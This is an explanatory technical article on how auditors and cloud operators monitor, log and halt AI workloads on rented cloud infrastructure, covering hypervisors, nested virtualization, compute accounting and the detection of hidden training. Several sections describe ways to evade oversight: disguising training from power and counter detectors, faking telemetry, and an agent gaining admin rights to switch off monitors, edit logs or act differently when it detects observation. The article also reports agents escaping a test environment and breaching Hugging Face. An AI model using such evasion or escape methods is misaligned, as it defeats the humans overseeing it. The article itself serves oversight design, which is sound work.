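# External monitoring and interruption of AI workloads on third-party cloud infrastructure

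## Who controls what when an AI system runs in a rented cloud

External monitoring and interruption of an AI workload means that an outside party, which neither built the AI system nor owns the machines it runs on, watches the system, keeps records of it, or stops it. The workload may be the training of a model, inference (using a trained model to answer requests), or agent software, in which a model acts through other programs. Much of this work runs on rented machines. According to *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework for responding to incidents with advanced models, most AI deployments, particularly large ones, run on clusters that cloud companies own. The outside party therefore needs help from at least one firm with its own interests, and often from two.

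### The parties

The tenant is the AI developer or deployer that rents the machines, and the cloud operator is the company that owns and runs them. The usual arrangement between them is "infrastructure as a service". *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011) describes this as an arrangement in which the tenant chooses and runs the operating system and applications, and perhaps controls some firewall settings, while the operator controls the underlying infrastructure. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, uses the same division in its *Shared Responsibility Model*. Amazon runs everything from the building up to the software that creates virtual machines, and the tenant is responsible for whatever it installs inside them.

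The auditor belongs to neither firm. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the auditor's work as verifying developers' safety and security claims and evaluating developers against relevant standards, using deep and secure access to non-public information. By default, an auditor has no such access and controls nothing. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels and regard the lowest as the peak of current practice. At that level, the auditor queries the model through an interface the developer provides and largely accepts the developer's statements without checking them.

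The hardware maker designs the processors and writes much of the software closest to them. It also creates the counters that measure how busy a GPU is, so an auditor who checks GPU utilization relies on the maker's instruments. The regulator operates no part of the machine, and its influence depends on what the law lets it demand from the other parties.

A tenant might rent 128 servers with 8 GPUs each, 1,024 GPUs in all, to serve a language model to its customers and run agents on the same machines. Eight GPUs is an ordinary number for a server. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) reports tests on a machine with eight NVIDIA A100 GPUs, and the cloud company Lambda lists a virtual machine type with eight of the newer B200s.

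### From the building to the agent's tools

At the lowest layer, the cloud operator controls physical access, cooling and electricity. It can measure how much power the 128 servers draw and can switch them off individually or together. Power readings show whether the servers are working hard, but don't reveal prompts or answers.

The operator also runs the network, so it can record which machines exchange data, when and how much, although the tenant will usually have encrypted the contents. Cutting the cluster's link to the internet keeps the agents from reaching outside services, but the GPUs can keep computing, and the 128 servers can still exchange data over their internal links until the operator closes those too.

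Each server also contains a small management computer, the baseboard management controller, which works independently of the main operating system. Lambda uses it to monitor hardware health and control a machine's startup sequence. Many AI servers also have a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processors and memory. These devices let the operator restart a server, withhold its startup disk or detach its storage without the tenant's consent.

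Above the firmware there is usually a hypervisor, the software layer that creates virtual machines. Each virtual machine, or guest, behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system, but the hypervisor decides which memory and devices the guest may use. The processor enforces this control through privilege levels. On the common x86 processors, applications run at a low level and the core of an operating system runs at a higher one, Ring 0. According to Di Pietro and Lombardi's *Virtualization Technologies and Cloud Security* (2018), Intel and AMD extensions dating from 2005 added a still more privileged level for the hypervisor, "Ring -1". The guest's operating system stays at Ring 0 and can run most instructions directly. When it attempts an operation reserved for the hypervisor, the processor switches to the hypervisor, a step called a VM exit, and the hypervisor handles the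 event and then resumes the guest.

From that position the operator can pause a guest, deny it a device or delete it. It can also read the guest's memory and processor state from outside, a technique called introspection, unless the tenant uses a confidential VM, whose memory the processor encrypts so that the host cannot read it.

The hypervisor gives the operator a weaker view of GPU work. Cloud operators commonly give a guest its GPU by passthrough, a direct connection that lets most of the GPU's work bypass the hypervisor. *Analyzing GPU Performance in Virtualized Environments* (Belkhiri and Dagenais, 2024) describes the speed as near that of a physical machine and names Google Cloud as a user of the method. With passthrough, each GPU serves only one virtual machine. The paper's experiments used Intel's GVT-g, which routes GPU requests through software on the host. Tracing the host alone,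 with nothing installed in the guest, recorded when each request was queued, sent to the hardware and finished. Passthrough leaves no such queue on the host, and GVT-g is not widely used in clouds. If each server in the example runs one guest with all eight GPUs attached, the operator's hypervisors supervise 128 guests but reveal almost nothing about the individual jobs on 1,024 GPUs.

Some tenants rent machines with no hypervisor, an arrangement called bare metal. Lambda gives these tenants direct access to the processor, memory, GPU and disk, but retains the management controller and the DPU, through which it sets the server's network identity and supplies its startup disk. Lambda says frontier labs are among the customers who prefer bare metal, so the workloads an auditor would most want to examine may run without a hypervisor.

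The tenant controls the guest operating system and the software that runs on it. An administrator of that system can see running programs, files and network connections, often before data is encrypted, and can end any program. Within the AI software, the tenant can read prompts, answers, model weights and the model's internal activations, and can refuse a single request or withdraw a whole model. Cloud operators cannot act as precisely. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, judged that an operator could readily shut off a customer's account but could not act against one model without looking at the customer's code or data.

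The top layer consists of the agents' tools, which include web browsers, code interpreters, databases, payment services and other agents. Many of these run elsewhere. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) gives the example of a financial analyst agent that depends on an outside company's model, an add-on from the enterprise that uses it, independently supplied tools and a second agent that retrieves documents. The paper proposes routing every external action through enforceable constraints and recording where each action came from. A gateway that enforces such constraints could block one payment and let the rest of the work continue. Switching off all 128 servers would not stop a job that an agent had already started on another company's machines.

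### Observing, logging and halting

An auditor needs to read data from a layer where the relevant fact can be observed. Heim and colleagues found that operators already collect data on power consumption and traffic between servers, and some collect GPU utilization, but they do not ordinarily inspect code or data. In the example, the operator can tell that 1,024 GPUs are busy and perhaps whether they are training or serving a model, but not that an agent is trying passwords on someone else's website.

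Logging a workload requires more than reading its activity, because the people and programs being recorded must not be able to alter or delete the record. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade evidence by the strongest adversary it withstands. An agent's own account of its actions withstands none. Logs that the provider controls withstand the agent, but the provider could alter them. Records that an outside witness has fixed cryptographically withstand later tampering, and records from software whose identity the hardware certifies also withstand fabrication when they are created.

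A record can be authentic but incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a survey of web addresses in which 74 readings stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the limit of the measuring tool. A cryptographic fingerprint of such a reading is genuine but covers only the beginning of the page. Similarly, an accurate log of 127 servers is incomplete if the agents' misconduct took place on a 128th.

Halting an AI workload requires control over it but not the ability to see what it is doing. A technician can cut the power to a row of servers without being able to read anything running on them, but this also stops harmless customer requests and erases any evidence in memory. Halting workloads selectively requires information from the upper layers, which the tenant controls.

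### Who cooperates

What an auditor can do in practice depends on which of the two firms helps.

| Who cooperates | Observe | Log | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant and cloud operator | All layers, from power draw to tool calls | Two sets of records that the auditor can compare | Anything from one agent action to the whole cluster |
| Cloud operator only | Power, traffic and hardware use; guest memory only where the hypervisor can read it | Hardware and connection records, mostly without content | Account, servers, network or power, with little selectivity |
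| Tenant only | Prompts, answers, tool calls and files inside the guest | Records from software that the tenant could alter | Whatever the tenant agrees to stop |

If both the tenant and the operator cooperate, the auditor can place a monitor where neither the tenant nor the AI system can easily reach it. One way is nested virtualization, in which the auditor's own hypervisor runs inside a virtual machine controlled by the operator's hypervisor. The auditor can also compare the tenant's records with the operator's. If the tenant's logs account for the work of 900 GPUs but the operator's measurements are consistent with 1,024, the difference of 124 needs an explanation.

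A cloud operator may cooperate with an auditor even when the tenant resists or doesn't know about the inquiry. What the auditor can see then depends on the type of machine the tenant rents. Introspection is at least technically possible on ordinary virtual machines, whereas bare metal and confidential VMs limit the auditor to firmware, network and power. The auditor can learn little about an agent's intentions at those levels but can still stop it.

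When only the tenant cooperates, the auditor may read every prompt but has no control over the operator's layers beneath the guest virtual machine and must take them on trust. Remote attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of which software it has loaded, can reduce that reliance on trust. However, it cannot give the auditor a way to halt the workload if the tenant stops cooperating or loses control of its own system.

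### Five sources of failure

The tenant is the most obvious party to suspect of misleading an auditor, since it supplies much of the evidence about itself. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated a developer who answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Across 1,500 small classifiers, access to the model's internals was decisive in catching the substitution, and the early hidden layers helped most. Small classifiers are very different from commercial language models, but an auditor who sees only what the tenant's software returns could be deceived in the same way.

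A cloud operator's monitoring can fail because its systems are compromised or because it has a conflict of interest. Di Pietro and Lombardi point out that an attacker inside a guest can exploit flaws in the hypervisor to reach the host and its other guests, which makes the operator's own readings unreliable. Conflicts of interest are harder to fix. Many AI developers run their own data centres, and Heim and colleagues warn that where developer and operator are essentially one entity, they may have an incentive to collude. In that situation, there is no separate operator to cooperate with outside monitors if the developer refuses.

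An auditor may depend on the firm it examines, or have too little time and access. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the only external investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to Goyal and colleagues. The researchers were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

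Using AI monitors adds a further weakness to an audit, because a monitor built on the same model family as the system under audit tends to miss the same things. Ghanem and Al-Bander express this with a formula from survey statistics, in which *n* monitors whose errors have correlation ρ are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.5, ten monitors are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more never raises that figure above two.

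Almost every technical safeguard depends at some point on the hardware maker. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype that runs safety tests inside protected hardware and certifies the result, but its users must still trust the hardware vendor. They could repeat the test on several vendors' products and choose which to believe, but then one broken product would be enough to leak the confidential model or test. Brundage and colleagues concede that a compromised hardware supply chain would go undetected even at the second-highest of their assurance levels. The highest level adds destructive testing of sample chips, but in January 2026 they considered that level infeasible for the time being.

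Finally, the AI system may defeat the controls even if every human party is honest. The agents in the Hugging Face case had escaped a testing environment before the breach. An agent that can run code inside a guest starts with the permissions the tenant gave it, but if it gains administrator rights, it can switch off a monitor in the same guest or edit the logs there. Moving the monitor outside the guest removes that opportunity, but the agent may still suspect that it is being observed and behave differently. Di Pietro and Lombardi note that guest code can quite easily detect that it is running in a virtual machine.

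## What the cloud operator can observe and stop from outside the guest

A cloud operator keeps detailed records of its customers to bill them, keep the machines healthy and detect fraud. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) gave the first full account of how those records could serve AI oversight. It proposed that the operator secure models against theft, record who uses how much computing power, verify what customers declare about their workloads, and enforce rules by restricting access. Operators can do the record-keeping and much of the verification without opening the guest, using data they largely have already.

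### What the operator records

The operator's customer file holds names, billing addresses, payment details, IP addresses and sometimes identity documents. A customer can falsify much of this, so Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing "enhanced due diligence" from finance, where a bank may commission a report on the ultimate owners of a high-risk corporate client. Such checks would be too expensive to run on every customer, but very few customers rent enough hardware to train a frontier model.

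Billing records are much harder for a customer to falsify, because the operator assigns the machines. For the tenant with 128 servers, they would show 1,024 GPUs, the type of network connecting them and the hours of use. The operator also meters the data entering and leaving the cluster. It allocates the tenant's storage, so it can measure how much the servers write and when, though it can't read the files if the tenant has encrypted them.

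Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial operators between October 2023 and February 2024 and found that operators often use their readings of power, traffic and GPU activity to tune their services. A tenant can distort these readings by changing how its workload runs, though this usually slows the workload. Readings from inside the GPU are difficult to collect on bare metal. They are also difficult to collect with passthrough, because the driver that normally reads the GPU's counters then runs in the guest.

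### Counting operations

Compute accounting means estimating how many arithmetic operations a customer's machines have performed. The basic formula is:

operations = number of GPUs × peak operations per second × seconds × utilization

Suppose each of the 1,024 GPUs has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 35% utilization, meaning it reaches 35% of that peak. Together they perform 1,024 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35, or about 3.6 × 10¹⁷, operations a second. Over 30 days (2,592,000 seconds), that comes to about 9.3 × 10²³ operations. If a rule required a report at 10²⁵ operations, the tenant would take about 323 days to reach that threshold.

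The bills show the number of GPUs and the hours, but an auditor has to measure or assume utilization. Without a trusted figure, the auditor can assume 100%. The cluster could then perform at most 2.65 × 10²⁴ operations in 30 days and could not reach 10²⁵ before day 113. The auditor could therefore rule out a violation in the first three months from the bills alone, but could not prove one after a year, because the GPUs might have been idle or used for something other than training.

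The auditor and the operator also need to agree on the peak speed, which depends on the chip and the numerical precision of the calculation. Heim and colleagues estimate that 10²⁶ operations would take around 60,000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs running for 90 days at 34% utilization. At a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second per GPU, that cluster would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, so the estimate either overstates the resources needed or assumes a lower peak speed.

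The threshold of 10²⁶ operations came from US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which Heim and colleagues used as their case study. The order required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second if they had very fast networking. Cloud operators were to identify foreign customers who trained models with more than 10²⁶ operations and report them to the Commerce Department, which proposed detailed rules in January 2024. Domestic developers were to report their own large training runs. The cluster of 1,024 GPUs would have fallen far below both thresholds. It has about 1% of the reportable speed and would need almost nine years to perform 10²⁶ operations at 35% utilization.

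*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) notes that the US government rescinded the order in January 2025. That removed the legal basis on which Heim and colleagues had hoped to build verification and enforcement, but the measurements they described don't depend on the order.

### Telling training from inference

A total of 9.3 × 10²³ operations could be one large training run, dozens of small ones or a month of answering customers' requests, so the operator can't identify a workload from the count alone. To distinguish these possibilities, it can use physical differences between training and inference.

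In each training iteration, the GPUs pass a batch of data forwards through the model, work backwards to calculate how each weight should change, exchange their results and update the weights. Each GPU has to wait for the slowest, so the whole cluster alternates between computing and communicating. Inference needs only the forward pass, and requests arrive whenever users send them.

These differences affect power draw. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the problems AI causes for power networks, describes training runs that keep thousands of chips near their rated power for days or months. A facility's draw can drop to an idle level of 20–25% within seconds and recover just as fast. Power draw during inference varies more randomly. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites an earlier study of cloud data centres in which synchronized peaks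 during training left only about 3% of power capacity spare, compared with about 21% during inference.

An operator could examine the example cluster in the following order, which extends a process that Heim and colleagues outline:

1. Check the hardware. A thousand GPUs joined by a fast network could train a large model, whereas the same number without fast links would be poorly suited to it.
2. Examine power and GPU utilization over several weeks. Training tends to keep utilization fairly constant, while inference rises and falls with demand.
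3. Compare internal and external traffic. Training produces heavy, regular exchanges between servers and little internet traffic. A cluster that serves customers receives requests and returns answers all the time.
4. Look at storage. A training run usually saves a copy of the model at intervals, which causes large, regular writes. A serving cluster mostly reads a finished model when it starts.
5. Compare the result with what the tenant has declared, and investigate if they disagree.

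To automate the middle steps, the operator would run known workloads on each type of cluster it sells, record the signals, and use them to set thresholds or train a classifier. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that reached 95% accuracy after being trained on data from over 3,000 jobs on MIT's Supercloud system. However, it identified which of ten model architectures a job used, not whether the job was training or inference, and the researchers had run most of the jobs themselves on a narrow range of hardware.

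Rahman and Tajdari tested whether training can be distinguished from other work. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine models of NVIDIA GPU and read nine built-in counters once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and utilization. Their random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, was 98.2% accurate on 30-second stretches of data. It correctly identified 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged about 3.1% of everything else as training.

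When training is rare, even a 3.1% false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. If an operator checked 1,000 workloads of which 20 were training, these rates would produce about 20 correct alarms and 30 false ones. The operator could reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence, but would then miss more training. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator to prefer a sensitive setting and a cloud operator to prefer one that rarely troubles legitimate customers. An auditor who receives only the operator's alarms therefore needs to know which setting produced them.

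A tenant may also disguise training. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented 20 families of disguise, such as slowing the GPU's clock, imitating cryptocurrency mining or hiding training among inference requests, and retrained the classifier after each round. The classifier averaged 92.2% accuracy on families it had not yet been trained on, but only 43–87% on the hardest ones, which exploited knowledge of the previous classifier. Disguises spread over several GPUs failed almost completely. Rahman and Tajdari attribute much of the detector's advantage to energy use. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a piece of text takes about three times as much as processing it. A tenant can spread the energy use over a longer period but can't avoid it.

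These results all assume that the counter readings are genuine, but whoever controls the software that reads the counters could invent values or replay old ones. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided that software by clamping a current probe around the power cables of a single NVIDIA H200. From 930 five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models absent from its training data.

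The most effective disguise in Gargiulo and Kulp's experiment mixed inference with short bursts of LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights. A detector built without examples of this disguise caught it 48–88% of the time. Detection rose to at least 98% when they added a rule for the brief dip in power during a weight update, though they designed the rule for this disguise. The disguises they tried reduced training speed by 28–69%. Using the method on the example cluster would require probes inside 128 servers and a way to stop anyone from moving them.

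A meter on the building's power supply would be easier to install. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that follows the roughly once-a-second cycle of training even as its rhythm drifts. In simulations where training was not disguised, it caught at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The meter has to take at least two readings a second to capture such a short cycle reliably, so an operator's existing power logs may be too coarse.

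Kimpson and colleagues found that the best way to disguise a training run was to vary the amount of work in each iteration drastically. This hid up to 73% of the five-minute observations, but the detector still identified at least 87% of such runs over a full day. In small-scale training, the disguise required 93–267% more computation to reach the same result. These detection rates have not yet been confirmed in a real data centre. The simulated training run accounted for 90% of the AI workload's peak power, whereas a real building may house many tenants. Other machinery whose power use follows a similar cycle could cause false alarms, and a large enough battery between the GPUs and the meter could hide the training cycle completely.

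Ordinary training methods that resemble these disguises also complicate classification. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a task, and training then updates its weights according to their scores. Long stretches of inference alternate with shorter bursts of training, even when the tenant is not disguising the workload.

### What these signals miss

A cloud operator can infer little about an agent's conduct from the amount of computation it uses. A language model needs roughly two operations per parameter to process one token, which is a word or part of a word. A model with 70 billion parameters would therefore need about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations to process a million tokens, as much text as several novels. The example cluster performs that many in less than half a second. An agent could plan and carry out a break-in without noticeably changing power draw or chip-hours.

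Network records are more useful for this purpose. Thousands of short connections to one company's login page would look suspicious even if the operator could not decrypt them. But an agent that collects public information for a customer may also make thousands of connections, and an agent that uses an outside browsing service may reach its target from that service's network, where the operator would not see the connections.

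A tenant can also divide a training run among several clouds. If it rented 256 GPUs from each of four operators, each operator would count only about 2.3 × 10²³ operations in 30 days. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) explains that newer training methods make this easier because the sites exchange data less often. The sites that trained INTELLECT-1 over the internet synchronized only once every 38 minutes. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents, but it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the largest training runs.

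Heim and colleagues think that splitting a frontier training run among cloud operators would be difficult. If a reporting threshold is just above today's largest models and the next generation needs ten times as much computation, a developer would need more than ten operators to stay below the threshold at each, and few operators have enough capacity. The argument is weaker for lower thresholds, because a tenant could stay below them with fewer and smaller clusters. It also doesn't rule out training at one cloud for a month and then moving to the next. To detect that, operators would have to monitor the rate of computation as well as the total.

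Sharing information between operators would help. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan (2023) suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. They propose using it for customers close to the threshold, and having operators report every six months how much computing power each region has rented. The matching works only if operators identify their customers correctly, since a customer could rent from each cloud through a different shell company.

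Finally, without independent evidence such as network taps or repeated computations, the auditor can only check whether the operator's records agree with one another. In the model that Kimpson and colleagues used, each GPU draws 850 watts at peak, so 1,024 of them would draw about 870 kilowatts. A bill for 512 GPUs would be hard to reconcile with a power log showing that much, but a dishonest operator could falsify the log too.

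### Stopping a workload from outside

The operator's ordinary controls differ in what they interrupt.

| Control | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse new machines | Growth of the workload | Everything already running |
| Detach a machine's network | Contact with users, outside tools and other servers | Computation inside the guest |
| Stop an instance (one rented machine) | All programs in that guest | Copies elsewhere, and a later restart from saved files |
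| Suspend the account | The tenant's ability to start or manage machines, and running machines if the operator stops them too | Work on other clouds |

Account suspension is already widely used, according to Heim and colleagues, but an operator can also apply pressure gradually by reducing the number of machines a tenant may use. Heim and Egan consider this flexibility the main advantage of rented computing over exported chips, which a government can't recall or slow down after the sale.

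Stopping one server can disrupt training far more than inference. The GPUs in a synchronized training run wait for one another, so stopping one of the cluster's 128 servers would normally stall the entire run until the tenant's software restarted it without that server. If the cluster were answering customers' requests instead, the tenant would lose less than 1% of its capacity. Workloads that can move or copy themselves between machines are even harder to stop. To preserve evidence in memory for an auditor, the operator should usually detach the network before stopping the instance.

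### How an auditor could use the operator's position

An auditor could receive periodic reports from the operator or have read-only access to its monitoring system, limited to the tenant's machines. Direct access to the raw measurements would be better, because the auditor could run its own classifier and choose its own alarm threshold. Heim and colleagues prefer to limit what the operator discloses. In one version of their proposal, regulators could request general usage figures, but the operator would keep detailed records confidential unless an investigation or court case required them. In another, the operator would report only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This protects customers' privacy, but the auditor would never learn about cases that the operator had wrongly judged harmless.

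The readings also need protection on their way to the auditor. Rahman and Tajdari recommend that hardware sign each reading and include a fresh, unpredictable value in it, so that nobody can substitute another workload's data or replay an old recording. They also recommend a protected path from the counter to the software that reads it, because a signature on a false reading would still be valid.

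The auditor could request a halt by sending the operator the account name, a list of machines and the action it wants. The operator's staff could then verify the request before carrying it out. For faster action, the operator could give the auditor a credential that permits only one operation, such as detaching the network from the 128 listed servers. The credential would not let the auditor read data or start machines, but anyone who stole it could take the tenant's service offline. The operator runs the system that checks the credential, so it could revoke the auditor's access at any time.

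## Running the guest on a second hypervisor controlled by the auditor

An auditor could use nested virtualization to gain its own controls instead of borrowing the operator's. The auditor's hypervisor runs inside a rented virtual machine, and the tenant's guest runs on top of that hypervisor. Engineers number the levels from the bottom, so the operator's hypervisor is L0, the auditor's is L1 and the guest is L2. In the example cluster, each of the 128 servers would run one copy of the auditor's hypervisor, which would supervise one guest with eight GPUs.

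### How one VM exit becomes thirteen

IBM designed its System z mainframes to run one hypervisor on top of another, and each hypervisor handles the events of the guest directly above it. Intel and AMD processors have only one hypervisor mode, which the operator's hypervisor occupies, so every VM exit on the server goes to the operator's hypervisor first, whether it comes from the guest or from the auditor's hypervisor. *The Turtles Project* (Ben-Yehuda, Day et al., 2010) showed how the lowest hypervisor can imitate hypervisor mode for the one above it, so that an unmodified hypervisor can run inside a virtual machine.

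The imitation depends on a record that the processor loads whenever it starts a guest, which Intel calls the virtual machine control structure. It holds the guest's register values, the values to restore when the hypervisor takes over again, and a list of events that should cause a VM exit. The auditor's hypervisor writes such a record for the guest, but the processor can't use it because its memory addresses are valid only inside the rented virtual machine. The operator's hypervisor therefore merges it with its own record for the rented machine, and the processor loads the merged version. The merged record has to include every exit event listed in the auditor's record, even those the operator has no use for.

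Ben-Yehuda and colleagues traced what happens when a guest executes `cpuid`, an instruction that reports the processor's features. Hypervisors intercept it because they may need to change the result, for instance to hide a feature.

1. The guest executes `cpuid`. The processor stops the guest and switches to the operator's hypervisor.
2. The operator's hypervisor works out that the auditor's hypervisor should handle this event. It copies the details into the auditor's control record and starts the auditor's hypervisor, as if the exit had gone there directly.
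3. The auditor's hypervisor reads seven fields of the record and writes four. Only software in hypervisor mode may perform these operations, so each one causes another exit to the operator's hypervisor, which carries it out and returns.
4. The auditor's hypervisor prepares the answer and executes the instruction that resumes a guest. This also requires hypervisor mode and causes one more exit.
5. The operator's hypervisor updates the merged record and restarts the guest.

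That makes 1 + 11 + 1 = 13 exits, compared with one for an ordinary virtual machine. The number depends on how much the middle hypervisor has to do. When a guest used an I/O port, an older way of communicating with devices, the middle hypervisor caused 31 additional exits on average.

Most of these exits come from reading and writing the control record. When Ben-Yehuda and colleagues modified the middle hypervisor to use ordinary memory operations instead, the 13 exits fell to two. Intel has since built a similar shortcut into its processors. According to *Out of Hypervisor (OoH)* (Bitchebe and Tchana, 2022), the shortcut lets a hypervisor inside a virtual machine read and write a shadow copy of the record directly. It doesn't remove the exit that starts the sequence or the one that resumes the guest.

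A tenant may also run its own virtual machines, for example to isolate code written by an agent. The guest would then contain a third hypervisor, and each of its exits could trigger a sequence like the one above. Ishii, Fukai and Shinagawa (2026) avoided this third level when testing hypervisors for nesting faults in *NecoFuzz* because they found it too slow and unstable. An auditor who adds a hypervisor may therefore force the tenant to give up this safeguard against its own agents.

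### Three translations for one memory address

A program refers to memory by virtual addresses, and the guest's operating system keeps a table that translates these into what it treats as physical addresses. In a nested guest, those are only positions in the memory that the auditor's hypervisor has assigned to the guest, so the auditor's hypervisor keeps a second table to translate them. The auditor's hypervisor itself has only part of the server's memory, so the operator's hypervisor keeps a third table.

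Computers translate memory in pages, usually of 4,096 bytes. Suppose a program uses its page 12:

program page 12 → guest page 300 → rented-machine page 7,300 → server page 907,300

The processor can use only two tables in succession, so the operator's hypervisor combines the last two into one that maps guest page 300 directly to server page 907,300. Ben-Yehuda and colleagues call this multi-dimensional paging.

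The combined table starts empty. When the guest first uses page 300, the missing entry causes an exit, and the operator's hypervisor looks the page up in the auditor's table. If the page is there and the auditor allows the access, the operator's hypervisor adds the entry to the combined table and resumes the guest. Otherwise, it forwards the event to the auditor's hypervisor. The operator's hypervisor also makes the auditor's table read-only, so that any attempt to change it causes an exit and the combined table can be kept up to date.

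The auditor can use this mechanism to control the guest. If the auditor's hypervisor marks page 300 as forbidden, the guest's next attempt to use that page passes control to the hypervisor, which can determine what happens next.

### Turtles, CloudVisor and later designs

The Turtles code extended KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. Ben-Yehuda and colleagues ran unmodified KVM and VMware Server as the middle hypervisor, with Linux and Windows guests above them. They mentioned intrusion detection from a hypervisor as a possible use, but their tests measured speed, using one processor core and no GPU.

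*CloudVisor* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) used nesting to protect tenants from the cloud's own software. It placed a small security monitor beneath Xen, the hypervisor that many clouds then used. Xen continued to allocate memory and processor time, but the monitor ran in hypervisor mode and intercepted every switch between Xen and its guests. Zhang and colleagues counted almost 8.5 million lines of code in Xen 4.0 and its management software, and about 5,500 in CloudVisor. Experts can check a monitor of that size line by line, and perhaps verify it mathematically.

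When a guest exits, CloudVisor saves its registers and gives Xen only the ones it needs to handle the event. CloudVisor records which virtual machine owns each page of memory, and if Xen tries to map a guest's page for itself, CloudVisor encrypts the contents first. It also encrypts data the guest writes to its virtual disk, and checks it against stored hashes (short cryptographic fingerprints) when the guest reads it back. If the check fails, CloudVisor stops the guest.

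The design protects against dishonest or careless employees of the cloud operator, but it assumes that the operator itself is honest and that nobody physically attacks the hardware. It doesn't guarantee that a guest keeps running, because Xen can still withhold processor time.

CloudVisor hides guests from the operator, but a monitor in the same position could instead be used to inspect them for an auditor, because no hypervisor beneath it could feed it false data. The operator would have to install the monitor and give up the most privileged position on its servers. The auditor would need proof that the monitor had started before anything else, which CloudVisor provides with a security chip that stores the monitor's hash.

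In *Protecting Cloud Virtual Machines from Commodity Hypervisor and Host Operating System Exploits*, Li, Koh and Nieh split the hypervisor in two instead of adding a layer. A small trusted core controls access to the guests' data, and a large untrusted part does most of the other work without access to it. The operator would still have to adopt this design, but the auditor would need to examine only the core. Ge, Kuo and Cui (2022) run the second hypervisor inside a confidential VM, where it can enforce rules on the guest without relying on software outside that VM.

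*Multi-Hypervisor Virtual Machines* (Gopalan, Kugve and colleagues, 2017) describes the design that comes closest to what an outside auditor needs. It lets several hypervisors share one guest, so that cloud customers could buy hypervisor services from third parties. The guest starts directly on the operator's hypervisor. A service hypervisor can then attach to the guest's memory, virtual processors or one of its devices, and detach later. Several services can share the guest's memory, but only one hypervisor at a time can control its processors or a particular device. A service can also subscribe to a range of memory pages and be notified when the guest uses them.

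An auditor could use such a system to monitor the guest's network card continuously and take over the guest's processors only for a snapshot. The rest of the time, the processors would run directly on the operator's hypervisor and avoid the multiplied exits. But the operator would have to modify its hypervisor, and every request to attach would go through that hypervisor.

### Where an auditor can rent nested virtualization

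In *Operating the Cloud from Inside Out* (2013), Spillner, Chaichenko and colleagues built a miniature cloud inside a single virtual machine, but at the time Microsoft Azure's hypervisor didn't support nesting and Amazon had left it switched off on EC2. The first major cloud began to support nesting in 2017, according to Ishii and colleagues. In 2022 Bitchebe and Tchana still wrote that Azure recommended it for testing, development and demonstrations. Azure now uses nesting itself in its confidential VMs on Intel processors.

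AWS followed in early 2026. Before then, The Stack reports, customers who needed hardware virtualization effectively had to rent bare-metal machines. According to InfoQ (2026), three families of virtual machine (C8i, M8i and R8i) support the feature, with either KVM or Microsoft's Hyper-V as the inner hypervisor. None of them has GPUs, so the example cluster could not use the feature as launched.

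Google Cloud permits only KVM as the inner hypervisor and does not allow one on its E2 machines or on any machine with an Arm processor. The Arm restriction matters for AI because NVIDIA pairs many of its recent data-centre GPUs with its own Arm processors.

On GPU machines with Intel or AMD processors, an auditor has to check that the operator allows nesting on that machine type and lets the inner hypervisor pass the GPUs to a guest. AWS says its nesting feature exposes processor extensions such as Intel VT-x inside the rented machine. Those extensions are enough to run a nested guest, but not to give it a GPU.

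### What the added layer can do

To pause the guest, the auditor's hypervisor interrupts each virtual processor, which causes an exit, and then doesn't resume any of them. Any virtual processor it misses will keep running. The guest's memory stays intact, so the auditor can examine it and later let the workload continue. The GPUs, however, will finish any work the guest has already given them.

The auditor can take a snapshot by pausing the guest and copying its memory and processor state. Copying 2 terabytes of memory at 10 gigabytes a second takes 200 seconds. Later snapshots need only the pages that have changed, and recent Intel processors can keep a list of them. Bitchebe and Tchana explain that the processor writes the address of each modified page into a buffer with 512 entries and causes an exit when the buffer is full. At 4,096 bytes a page, that is one exit for every 2 megabytes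 of modified memory. The auditor's hypervisor can use this feature only if the operator's hypervisor makes it available. These snapshots also omit the GPUs' own memory, which holds the model's weights and most intermediate results while the model is running.

Disk and network requests are easier to record, provided the auditor's hypervisor gives the guest a virtual disk and network card. Each request then passes through the auditor's software, which can log its time, size and destination, or refuse it. Ben-Yehuda and colleagues found that a nested guest used the network fastest when it had direct access to the real card, but neither hypervisor handles the traffic in that setup. An auditor concerned about agents could let the servers exchange training data over direct connections and require internet traffic to go through a virtual card. The log would include an agent's contacts with outside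 websites but not the much larger exchanges between servers.

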